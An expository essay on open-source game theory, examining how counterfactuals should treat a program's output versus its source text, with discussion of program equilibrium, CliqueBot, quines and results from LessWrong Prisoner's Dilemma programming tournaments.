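# When Other Programs Read an Agent's Source Code: What a Counterfactual Should Rewrite

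## A program as instructions and as text, and three ways to rewrite it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, and most versions of it compare what would happen if the agent took each available action. Game theory extends the comparison to several agents whose payoffs depend on one another's choices. The comparison becomes ambiguous when the agents are computer programs that can read each other's source code, a setting that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call open-source game theory in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Source code determines what a program does, and it is also text that other programs can read. So "what if the agent had acted otherwise?" could mean a change in what the program does, in the text that others read, or in both.

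Ten lines of Python-like code are enough to raise the problem:

```
def world():
    text = source(agent)     # the agent's source code, as a string
    theirs = reader(text)    # another program receives the string
    mine = agent()           # the agent itself runs
    pay = {}
    pay["C", "C"] = 2
    pay["C", "D"] = 0
    pay["D", "C"] = 3
    pay["D", "D"] = 1
    return pay[mine, theirs]
```

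This is a *world program*, which computes the agent's payoff and contains the agent, the agent's text, or, as here, both. The line `mine = agent()` is a *call site*, a place where the world program runs the agent and uses the result. The function `reader` is a *reader*, a part of the world program that receives the agent's source text as a string. A reader can do anything a program can do with a string, such as run it or search for proofs about it. A reader that only checks whether the string equals some stored text is a *comparer*. In this program, the reader's result serves as an opponent's move.

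The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where C stands for "cooperate" and D for "defect". Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then the opponent's:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating against the same move by the opponent, but two defectors get 1 each while two cooperators get 2 each. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses these numbers, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for the lone defector. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas because the definition depends only on the ranking of the four payoffs.

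### The two roles of a program

A program can serve as a set of instructions, and it can also serve as a file that the program itself or other programs can read and compare. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) credits this idea to John von Neumann's "first draft" of the 1940s and notices that it matters for games.

In his example, two programmers each submit a program that decides whether to open a private resource, such as disk space, to public use. The obvious programs consist of a single instruction, to cooperate or to defect. But a program can also read the other program's file and act on its contents. For example, one program cooperates only if the other's text is identical to its own. Two copies of that program form a *program equilibrium*, which is a set of programs, each able to read the others, where no player gains by submitting a different one.

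Critch and colleagues have a notation that keeps the roles apart. An agent `A` is a function, and `A.source` is a string holding a valid copy of its code. The outcome of a game is then the pair

`(agent1(agent2.source), agent2(agent1.source))`

in which each agent appears twice, once as something to run and once as something to read. Decision theorists had written down a similar world program some years before. Dai's (2009) *Towards a New Decision Theory* has a program `P` that calls the agent `S` on one branch of a coin toss, and on the other branch passes `S` itself to a function named `Omega_Predict`. To work out what its choice is worth, the agent has to look inside `Omega_Predict` and estimate how accurate the prediction is.

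### Why a fixed text cannot output something else

Slepnev's (2010) *What a reduction of "could" could look like* poses the question in a simple setting with two deterministic functions, `agent()` and `world()`. `agent()` returns an action and has access to the source code of both functions. `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a payoff, which the agent tries to make as large as possible.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about prediction. One box holds 1,000. Another holds 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expects it to take both. His `world()` never reads the agent's source code. It calls `agent()` in two places, once to fill the second box and once to get the agent's choice, so an agent that takes one box gets 1,000,000 and an agent that takes both gets 1,000. A commenter on the post pointed out that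 such cases could be solved very simply by replacing every call with a constant, running the program, and picking the constant with the best result. Slepnev, whose own agent instead searches for proofs of what each action implies, conceded that his method adds little in this class of worlds. But if `world()` inspects the agent's source code, he wrote, "all bets are off", because the world could single out any particular solution and penalize it.

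Even without readers there is something strange about the exercise. Take the one-line agent

`def agent(): return "D"`

Anyone can prove that the program returns D by tracing its execution. "This text returns C" is therefore necessarily false, like "7 is even". When people ask what would have happened if someone had struck a match, they imagine a slightly different past and work out what would follow under the laws of nature. Here the text is fixed and the rules of the programming language determine its output, so there is nothing to vary.

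Ordinary logic and conditional probability then fail to give useful counterfactuals. In ordinary logic a false premise implies everything, so if the text doesn't return C, "if this text returns C, the payoff is 2" and "if this text returns C, the payoff is a million" are both true. With conditional probability, an agent that is certain of its own action and conditions on a different one divides zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate if it output something other than what it does, and how that would affect other algorithms. They are not sure the question is meaningful.

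### Rewriting the output, the text, or both

One can get some way without answering them. A world program is itself a text, and anyone can edit it and run the edited version. Let *e* be the value that the call sites return and *q* the string that the readers receive. Then W(e, q) is the payoff that the world program computes from the two. For the ten lines above,

W(e, q) = pay[e, reader(q)].

Let *s* be the agent's actual text. In the actual world, *q* is *s*, and *e* is whatever *s* outputs. But W has a value for every pair of *q* and *e*, including pairs in which the text *q* would never output *e*. Computing such a value involves no contradiction unless someone describes the result as a world in which *q* ran and returned *e*.

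Three kinds of edit are possible:

- *Output-only rewriting* evaluates W(a, s). The call sites return action *a*, and the readers still receive the actual text.
- *Rewriting both* evaluates W(a, t), where the *replacement text* *t* outputs *a* and takes the place of the agent's text everywhere.
- *Text-only rewriting* gives the readers another text *t* while the agent's action stays as it is.

To see the difference, suppose the opponent reading the text only searches it for the phrase `return "D"`, defects if it finds it, and cooperates otherwise. Let *s* be the one-line defector above and let *t* be the same line with C in place of D.

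| | Readers receive *s* | Readers receive *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Call sites return D | 1 (the actual world) | 3 (text-only) |
| Call sites return C | 0 (output-only) | 2 (rewriting both) |

If this agent had cooperated, it would have lost 1 under output-only rewriting and gained 1 under rewriting both. Output-only rewriting leaves the text unchanged, so the text no longer matches what the program does. Rewriting both keeps them consistent but considers a different program.

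*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes a related gap in the theory of program equilibrium, which does not guarantee that the programs would have been the same if the players had picked a different strategy. The paper's own solution concept requires the players to be transparent to each other in all possible worlds. Rewriting both the instructions and the text preserves this transparency, because the readers always hold a text that produces the action. Output-only rewriting preserves it only for the action actually taken.

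Rewriting both is also incomplete until someone says which *t* to use, because endlessly many texts output C. One of them is

`def agent(): return "C"  # never return "D"`

and the scanning opponent, which cannot tell a comment from an instruction, defects against it. The payoff drops from 2 to 0, although the agent cooperates in both cases. Two kinds of replacement suggest themselves. A *constant program* ignores its input and always returns *a*. A *patched copy* is the agent's own text with some small change that makes it return *a* on this occasion. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, assume that every constant program is available to the players, and they write the program that always plays *a* simply as *a*. That shorthand does no harm in their setting, where the players choose programs. For an agent whose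 text already exists, it would erase the distinction between returning *a* and having the text of a program that always returns *a*.

W also assumes that someone has found all the call sites. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov varies Newcomb's problem so that the predictor runs a function `agent2()`, which computes the same output as `agent()` but need not otherwise resemble it. Suppose the agent takes one box. If we edit only the visible call to `agent()` so that the agent takes both, the second box stays full and the payoff is 1,001,000, which no agent in this world can obtain. W gives sensible payoffs only if the hidden duplicate also counts as a call site. Soares and Fallenstein stress that finding such duplicates is hard in general. A reader poses a different problem because it is unclear which text it should be given, even though the place where the text goes in is visible.

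### The actual-world condition

Any rule must assign a counterfactual to every action, including the one the agent actually takes. The *actual-world condition* requires that the counterfactual for that action be the actual world.

Output-only rewriting meets the condition automatically: if *s* outputs D, then W(D, s) just is the actual payoff. Rewriting both meets it only if the rule for choosing replacement texts hands back *s* itself when the action is the real one. Suppose the rule always produces texts of the form

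`def agent(): x = "D"; return x`

with the chosen action in quotation marks. The scanning opponent does not find its phrase in this text, so it cooperates, and the rule assigns defection a payoff of 3. The agent with text *s* does defect, and it gets 1.

That mismatch is the practical reason to want the condition. An agent that compares actions by their counterfactual payoffs expects to receive the highest payoff it calculated. Without the condition, that expectation can be wrong even when the agent knows everything about its world.

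Philosophers have a more general reason. In the standard semantics, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* describes a constraint called strong centering, under which every world is the unique closest world to itself. A weaker version, which lets other worlds tie for closest, is enough for modus ponens, the inference from "if A were true, C would be true" and "A is true" to "C is true". Most theorists accept that inference for logically simple counterfactuals. Causal models contain the same idea. The blog post *provability counterfactuals vs three* (2015) proposes three axioms from Galles and Pearl's work on causal counterfactuals as a baseline for judging other kinds of counterfactuals. Under one of those axioms, composition, setting a variable to the value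 it has anyway changes nothing else.

The condition is weak, though, because it constrains the counterfactual for only one action. A comment under Slepnev's post gives an example of an agent that meets the condition and still chooses badly. Let `world()` return 1,000 if the agent outputs 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent relies on a faulty probability module that assigns near-certainty to a payoff of 1 for output 1 and a payoff of 5 for output 2. The agent outputs 2 and receives 5, as the module predicted, but it would have received 995 more by outputting 1.

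### Readers that respond only to behaviour

The scanning opponent treated two texts differently although both always cooperate. A *behaviour-only reader* never does this, because it gives the same result for any two texts that behave alike on all inputs. One example is a reader that runs the text on a chosen input, waits for it to finish, and uses only the output. A reader that measures the text's length is not behaviour-only, since texts of different lengths can behave alike.

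With behaviour-only readers, if two replacement texts *t* and *t′* behave alike on all inputs, then W(a, t) = W(a, t′), however they are worded. Behaving alike on the current input is not enough. In a program game the agent's input is normally the opponent's source code, and a constant cooperator may act the same as a patched copy against the present opponent but differently against others. A behaviour-only reader can test the text on those other inputs and so tell the two apart.

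The distinction between a program and the function it computes also came up for the world program in the discussion of Slepnev's setting. One commenter observed that, with finite resources, one may be able to prove different things about two programs that compute the same results. Whether a reader counts as behaviour-only can therefore depend on how long it can run.

### Two questions about one program

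"What should this program do?" can mean either which text to submit (the *designer's question*) or which action an existing text should output (the *agent's question*).

The designer looks for the text *t* that maximizes W(e, t), where *e* is the output of *t*. Each text is paired with its real output, so the designer never has to imagine a program doing what it does not do. Against the scanning opponent, the best submission is a text that defects without containing the phrase the opponent looks for, such as the one with the variable `x`, which earns 3. The agent starts from a fixed *s*, so it does have to consider counterfactuals in which *s* outputs something else.

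Game theorists mostly ask the designer's question. Critch and colleagues describe a higher-level game in which designers choose the agents, which then play the original game. Duclaux and colleagues formalize this with a function *run*, which takes two programs and returns the action the first plays when it reads the second. An outcome map then turns a pair of programs into a pair of actions, so each player's payoff is a function of the submitted programs. Decision theorists move more readily between the designer's question and the agent's. Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm with access to its own source code *S*, which is the agent's position. A few sentences later, Dai explains that "run *S*" is no answer because the point is to find out what *S* should be, which is the designer's question.

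Slepnev relied on this difference when a commenter asked how to compare one agent program with another. He replied that the agent cannot see where `world()` ends and `agent()` begins, but the people who wrote the problem can, and they can compare what `world()` returns for different implementations of `agent()`. Demski and Garrabrant are warier of this outside view. They argue that one can consider plugging in different agents only after dividing the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. They regard that division, which an agent inside the world is not given, as most of the work.

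The best choice for a programmer also depends on timing. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. A programmer who can edit the agent after the copying should make it defect, since the edit changes only one player. But if the programmer writes the algorithm before the copying, it should cooperate, because both players will run it.

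### How a program can contain its own text

Many of the programs in this literature refer to their own source code, if only to compare it with someone else's. At first sight this looks impossible, since a text that quoted itself in full would have to be longer than itself. The way around it is to store a template with a gap and to fill the gap with the template. Two lines of Python suffice:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t'
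me = t % t
```

The first line stores a template. The second replaces the template's `%r` marker with the template itself, in quotation marks. The variable `me` then holds the exact text of the two-line program. Programs that reproduce their own text are called *quines*, and Rogers' fixed-point theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that every general-purpose programming language has them. The agent and the universe in Demski and Garrabrant's examples use the same technique to refer to each other. The program that cooperates only with an identical text can use it too, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) discusses a version that does.

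The language can also give a program its own text directly. Oesterheld assumes that each program has access to its own source code and notes that quines would give the same results. In Tennenholtz's programming language, the expression MY PROGRAM stands for the text of whichever program contains it, and MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted that program, so several players can submit the same text and still act differently.

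When someone rewrites a program and the replacement text contains MY PROGRAM, the expression automatically refers to the replacement. But a quine has to be changed in both its working code and its template, because editing only the working code leaves the program with an outdated record of its own text.

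## Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with an identical text

In Tennenholtz's programming language, the program that cooperates only with an identical text has three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0);
ELSE DO(0,1);
STOP;
```

`P1` and `P2` are the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted, and the first line compares them character by character. `DO` chooses the player's action. The two numbers after it are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting, so `DO(1,0)` means certain cooperation. If the texts differ, the program defects on the second line. The last line is only for clarity, since a program halts after carrying out a `DO`.

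The language has no loops, so every program in it halts. A program that chose its move by running its opponent might never finish if the opponent did the same. Comparing two finite texts always finishes, whatever the programs would do when run.

Suppose both players submit the three lines. The texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits any other program instead, the texts differ and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 0 if the new program cooperates and 1 if it defects, both less than 2. Slepnev's short proof in *loebian cooperation version 2* uses the same two cases. The same argument applies to player 1, so two copies of the program form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's proof uses letters instead of numbers for the payoffs and covers every Prisoner's Dilemma. A deviator gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is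 by definition lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating against the same move, but a player who submits a different program does not face the same move. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* explains that in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the other players' strategies would have been the same if one player had chosen differently. Program equilibrium applies this assumption to programs. When player 2 deviates, player 1's program stays the same, but player 1's move changes because the program reads player 2's text.

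Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so reading source code makes cooperation possible between self-interested players but does not guarantee it.

### The general theorem

Tennenholtz extends the result to games with any finite number of players and actions. The extension uses each player's *minimax value*, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player. For player *i* it is

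v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *i*'s payoff).

Player *i*'s minimax value is the payoff *i* gets by replying as well as possible after the others choose their strategies to hurt *i* the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent does the most harm by defecting, and the best reply is to defect too, so each player's minimax value is 1.

According to the theorem, program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could obtain by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, as long as every player gets at least their minimax value. They cannot produce any other payoffs.

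To construct the equilibrium, all *n* players submit one and the same text. It contains a table of strategies X(i, j). The diagonal entry X(i, i) is player *i*'s part in the agreed outcome. Every other entry X(i, j) is what player *j* should do to punish player *i*. The program then works in two steps:

1. It goes through the players from 1 to *n*, skipping its own number. If player *i*'s text differs from its own, it plays X(i, MY INDEX) and stops.
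2. If every text matches, it plays X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX).

When everyone submits this text, every comparison succeeds and the players get the agreed payoffs. If player *i* alone submits something else, the other players' programs detect the mismatch and carry out the punishment, which leaves player *i* with at most v_i. The agreed payoff was at least that much, so player *i* gains nothing by deviating. Punishing may lower the other players' payoffs, but they have already submitted their programs and cannot change them.

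The equilibrium need not treat the players equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, if player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, their average payoffs are 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p. With p = 1 and q = 3/4, player 1 always cooperates, player 2 defects a quarter of the time, and they get 1.5 and 2.25. The construction supports this arrangement too, because both payoffs are above 1, the most a player could get by submitting a different text.

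The players must randomise independently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, make this explicit by requiring the payoffs to be "feasible (without correlation)". In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, two players get 2 and 1 if both choose *a*, 1 and 2 if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. If they could use a shared coin to choose between the two good outcomes, they would average 1.5 each. That average requires their choices always to match, but independent random choices sometimes differ, so Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out payoffs of 1.5 each.

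### McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein

The idea of cooperating with an identical program is twenty years older than Tennenholtz's paper. McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard reached it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's article just before his own went to print.

Howard imagines a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's program as data. Players cannot recognise individual opponents, only what Howard calls types, and two players are of the same type if they have the same program. His program MIRROR cooperates with its own type and defects against everyone else. Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors enter, and each player meets every other player once. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each defector scores 9 points from nine games of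 mutual defection. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

Tennenholtz's language supplies both texts under the names `P1` and `P2`. Howard's programs receive only the opponent's text, so he has to show that a program can recognise its own text. His solution, a variant of the quine, is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest of it is the same passage in quotation marks. An appendix implements this in 37 lines of BASIC. The first eighteen lines are the instructions, the next eighteen repeat them as data, and the last is `END`. The program compares its data first with the opponent's instructions and then with the opponent's data.

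In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) adapts Howard's device and shows that two copies of the resulting machine are in equilibrium. He also gives a two-player precursor of the general theorem. It covers any outcome for which each player has a punishing action that leaves the other no better off than under that outcome, whatever the other does.

Rubinstein compares two reasons for cooperating. When both players adopt "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates", it doesn't determine what they do, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids this problem because a machine can check likeness without first finding out what the opponent will do.

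The program's usual name, CliqueBot, is more recent. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) use it in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* because the program cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Its main virtue, they note, is that it is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The only opponent it cooperates with is CliqueBot, which cooperates back.

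### One extra space

Here are two versions of CliqueBot, in a language that gives each program its own text as `me` and the opponent's as `other`:

```
def agent(me, other): return "C" if other == me else "D"
def agent(me, other): return "C" if other == me else  "D"
```

The second version has an extra space before `"D"`. Each version cooperates with its own copies, but when the two meet, both comparisons fail, both programs defect, and the players get 1 each instead of 2. Their designers had the same intention and wrote the same code except for a space that has no effect when the code runs.

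Howard noticed that extra spaces would split his players into types that do not cooperate with each other. In his tournament, ten identical MIRROR programs would get 18 points each. If five had one spacing and five had another, each would get 13, the same as when the other five were unconditional defectors. With ten different spacings, each would get 9. Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that such programs also defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

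One can relax the comparison. LaVictoire and colleagues consider adding a list of acceptable programs. The designer must make sure that every program on the list would cooperate with the new version, and two programs can cooperate only if their designers anticipated each other. Nakayama generalises Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs, given a computable rule that sorts programs into families. A rule that ignores spacing would put the two versions above in the same family.

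CliqueBot cannot simply switch from comparing texts to the more natural test of whether the two programs behave alike. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, no program can decide this for every pair of programs. They instead use a restricted language in which programs can check conditions on each other's behaviour. Other researchers use programs that search for proofs about the opponent or simulate it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tries a looser test of resemblance, in which a language model, DeepSeek-V3, is given the opponent's code and the history of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and encouraged to cooperate if the programs are similar.

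CliqueBot's strictness protects it from near-copies that defect. Changing `"C"` to `"D"` in the code above alters one character and produces an unconditional defector. A program that forgave one-character differences would cooperate with that defector and get 0. Howard compares the problem to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Mutants that carry the label without the altruism can exploit the altruists. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because the text it checks as a label also determines the behaviour.

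### The counterfactuals for a comparer

CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own. For the question of what a counterfactual should rewrite, it helps to begin with a simpler opponent, a comparer that holds one particular text and cooperates if it receives exactly that text:

```
def reader(text):
    return "C" if text == stored else "D"
```

Let `stored` hold *s*, the text of the agent that is about to play. The calculation below does not come from the papers above, which compare submitted programs and do not address how a fixed program should evaluate its alternatives. It needs only this reader and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0.

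| | Comparer receives *s* | Comparer receives any other text |
|---|---|---|
| Call sites return C | 2 | 0 |
| Call sites return D | 3 | 1 |

A match adds 2 to the agent's payoff whatever the agent does, and defecting adds 1 whether or not the texts match. The three kinds of rewriting differ in which of these amounts they change. The result of rewriting both also depends on which replacement texts are chosen and, in one version, on what *s* actually does.

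| Rewriting | Payoff for C | Payoff for D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 2 | 3 | D |
| Both, with constant programs | 0 | 1 | D |
| Both, keeping *s* for the actual action, if *s* cooperates | 2 | 1 | C |
| Both, keeping *s* for the actual action, if *s* defects | 0 | 3 | D |
| Text only, if *s* cooperates | 0 | – | – |
| Text only, if *s* defects | – | 1 | – |

Under output-only rewriting, the comparer always receives *s* and so cooperates. In the agent's calculation, the opponent's move is therefore fixed, and defecting against a fixed move scores 1 more than cooperating.

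With constant programs as replacements, the comparer never receives *s* (unless *s* is itself one of them), so it always defects. Defecting is again better by 1, but both payoffs are now 2 too low. The rule breaks the actual-world condition, because an agent that follows it and defects expects to get 1 but actually gets 3.

One can repair this by keeping *s* for the actual action and using a patched copy of *s* for the other action. The patch can be arbitrarily small, since the comparer reacts to any difference. If *s* cooperates, its actual payoff is 2. Had it defected, it would have gained 1 from defecting and lost 2 from the mismatch, leaving 1. If *s* defects, its actual payoff is 3. Had it cooperated, it would have lost both the 1 and the 2, leaving 0. So whichever action the agent actually takes has the higher payoff.

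This holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The cooperating agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, while the defecting agent compares defecting against a cooperator with cooperating against a defector. In both comparisons, the outcome that goes with the agent's actual action is better.

A rule under which any action the agent takes comes out best is not much help to an agent that is still deciding. The agent does not yet know which action it will take, so it does not know for which action to keep *s*. Whichever action it provisionally assumes it will take, the calculation favors that action. If it instead keeps *s* for each action as it considers it, it gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, the same result as output-only rewriting. Something other than comparing payoffs has to determine which of the two consistent answers the program gives.

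Text-only rewriting measures how much an agent gains from being recognised and does not compare actions. Without the match, the payoff falls from 2 to 0 for an agent that cooperates and from 3 to 1 for one that defects.

Some programs that read an opponent's code are less sensitive to changes in it. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld mentions a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". If a patch changes only later characters, rewriting both the code and the output gives the same payoffs as rewriting only the output. Tennenholtz's program is the extreme case because it detects any patch.

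Using search-and-replace to change every *s* in the world program to *t* would also change the string stored inside the comparer. The comparer would then find that the text it receives matches its stored string and cooperate, so the payoffs would again be 2 and 3. But the stored string belongs to the opponent, and nothing in the program ties it to the agent. The opponent could instead store *s* backwards and reverse each text before comparing, and search-and-replace would miss it. W(e, q) therefore changes what readers receive but not the data they already hold.

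### Which text to submit, and which to store

The designer's question is easier. Suppose a designer knows which text the comparer holds and can submit any text. An exact copy of the stored text brings 2 if that text cooperates and 3 if it defects, while any other text brings at most 1. The designer should therefore submit the copy, even without knowing what it does. The repaired version of rewriting both gives the same answer in each of its two cases.

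So far we have taken the stored text as given. If the opponent also has a designer, that designer chooses what to store and has payoffs to consider. When the opponent faces a program with the stored text, it cooperates, and it gets 2 if that program cooperates too. If that program defects, the opponent gets 0, whereas a constant defector would have got at least 1. A sensible designer therefore stores only a text that cooperates. CliqueBot meets this requirement automatically because it looks for its own text. A comparer that stores someone else's text is exploitable unless its designer has checked what that text does.

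An agent that reasons by output-only rewriting does badly against the comparer. If an opponent stores the agent's text, the agent calculates 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects. Anyone who knows how the agent reasons can predict this and will not store its text. Without the match, the agent calculates 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects again and gets 1. A text that reliably cooperates with the comparer would get 2. The agent could get 3 only from an opponent whose designer had made a mistake or did not care about the payoff.

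A defender of output-only rewriting can reply that the agent made no error in either situation. When the comparer held *s*, the agent got 3, the highest payoff in the table. When the comparer held something else, the agent could not have got more than 1 by acting differently, because its action does not affect what the comparer holds. This reply is correct if the world program begins after the opponent's designer has finished. If the world program also includes the designer's inspection of *s*, the inspection is another reader that a counterfactual has to deal with. For example, if the designer tests *s* by running it against the comparer and stores *s* only if *s* cooperates, that test run is a call site. Output-only rewriting must then change the test's result too, and it gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

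Both designers will be content only if the stored text does more than cooperate. If *s* always cooperates, the comparer's designer could replace the comparer with a program that always defects and get 3 instead of 2. To prevent this, *s* has to cooperate with the comparer and defect against other programs, so it has to recognise the comparer's text. The designers can't simply paste each other's full programs into their own, because each text would then have to be longer than the other.

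The self-recognition technique gets around this. Howard observes that a small modification yields two different programs, P and Q, each of which recognises and cooperates with the other but does not recognise itself. Rubinstein sets the construction of such a pair as an exercise. If P and Q defect against all other programs, they form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two copies of CliqueBot do. Each player gets 2, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1.

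### An opponent that is a running copy

In Tennenholtz's equilibrium the opponent is not a comparer with a stored text. It runs the same program as the agent. With *run(x, y)* for the action that program *x* takes when it reads program *y*, and *s* now standing for the text of CliqueBot, the game contains these two lines:

```
mine = run(s, s)
theirs = run(s, s)
```

The two lines perform the same calculation on the same input. There are now more ways to edit the world, because *s* is both the program each player runs and the text each player reads.

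| Edit | Payoff for C | Payoff for D |
|---|---|---|
| Change the output on the first line only | 2 | 3 |
| Change the output on both lines | 2 | 1 |
| Replace player 1's program by a constant program | 0 | 1 |
| Replace player 1's program only to consider D | 2 | 1 |
| Replace both players' programs by a constant program | 2 | 1 |

The player gets the payoff of 3 only if the same calculation returns D in one place and C in another. No program the player could submit would produce this, because the opponent defects against any text other than *s*. If the opponent's run of *s* counts as a call site, as the hidden duplicate did in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, output-only rewriting favours cooperation. The same rule favours defection against a comparer that stores *s* as data and never runs it, because the agent's output has no duplicate there. A comparer that quotes all of *s* also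 cannot be a copy of *s*, because it is longer.

One program can compare its opponent's text both with another program's text and with its own. Howard describes a tournament with slow programs and a single type of fast program, which has time to work out what a slow program will do and then makes the same move. A slow program stores a listing of the fast program as data and cooperates if the opponent's text matches it. Otherwise, the slow program checks whether the opponent is a copy of itself, in the same way as MIRROR.

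Howard also considers the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, so their cooperation does not take place in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He answers that programs could compare only the subroutine they use for this game. They could then differ in everything else, including their records of past games, and still recognise each other. He regards such programs as separate individuals, just as human twins are.

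This answer is incomplete for counterfactuals, because the shared subroutine is still one calculation that runs in two places. Changing its output in both places gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, as with full copies, so someone could attribute the cooperation to the shared calculation rather than to the programs reading each other's text.

The pair P and Q separates the two explanations. P is the agent and Q is its opponent. Their texts differ, and Q cooperates only if the text it receives matches its description of P. If the counterfactual changes only what P's call site returns, Q still receives P's original text and cooperates, so P would get 3 by defecting. If P's designer instead submits a version patched to defect, Q finds a mismatch and also defects, so the payoff is 1. The designer therefore has a reason to leave P as it is, even though Q is not a copy of P and never runs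 it.

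## Readers in practice: two tournaments and code hashes

CliqueBot detects every edit, even those that make no difference when the program runs. Most readers written for real contests don't check the whole text, so they miss some edits. Two programming contests on the forum LessWrong produced a good collection of such readers.

### Twenty-one programs and a rerun

In the first contest, held in 2013, each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played every other program once, for the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The organiser wanted nobody to gain by failing to finish or by tricking an opponent into failing.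 Programs did not receive their own text and could not open files, so a program that needed its own text had to be a quine.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites this outcome as a sign of how badly attempts to analyse opponents' code had failed.

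However, twenty games per program is a small sample when several players choose moves at random. Three entries had the same strategy of always cooperating, but scored 24, 28 and 26. A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times and posted the average scores. The three cooperators' averages were within 0.06 points of one another, and the order at the top changed.

| Entry | What it did | First run | Average of 100 runs | Rank by average |
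|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected against all but the three cooperators | 33 | 37.08 | 1 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 | 3 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 | 6 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 | 7 |

So ignoring the opponent's code was not the best strategy in this field. But the rerun does not show that careful reading paid off either, because the two leaders did well by defecting. Selbram's program was supposed to imitate its opponent after testing whether the opponent could reproduce its own text, but in the first run it never cooperated. It scored 34 points. Twenty rounds of mutual defection would have brought 20, and each opponent that cooperated added 2, so seven programs cooperated with it. According to a participant who checked,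 all but two of these would also have cooperated every time with a program written only to defect.

Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit. Quinn expected only 1 point against such opponents anyway, and the delay reduced the opponents' score from 1 to 0.

### Readers that look for words

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot finished last in both the original run and the averages. It searched its opponent's text for certain words. A participant who read the code found that it cooperated with selbram's program because the text contained "quine". It would also cooperate with an unconditional defector whose text contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". In Scheme, `eval` runs a piece of text as code, and a thread can set a time limit on the run. These words suggest that a program is doing something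 sophisticated, but they are weak evidence of whether it will cooperate.

Consider how this reader treats the two simplest Scheme programs:

```
(lambda (x) 'C)
(lambda (x) 'D)
```

Neither contains any of the three words, so the reader cooperates with both. An agent with the first text gets 2. If it had defected, it would have got 3, whether the counterfactual changes only the output or also replaces the first text with the second. Replacing the text reverses what the program does without changing the reader's response. Yet renaming a variable called `quine` in a program could change how the reader responds to it.

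Another entrant had written a program that tried to recognise itself. After the tournament, they advised anyone who might face the same programs again to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source. Any program can carry such a token, so it is like a green beard without the gene that makes its bearers help each other.

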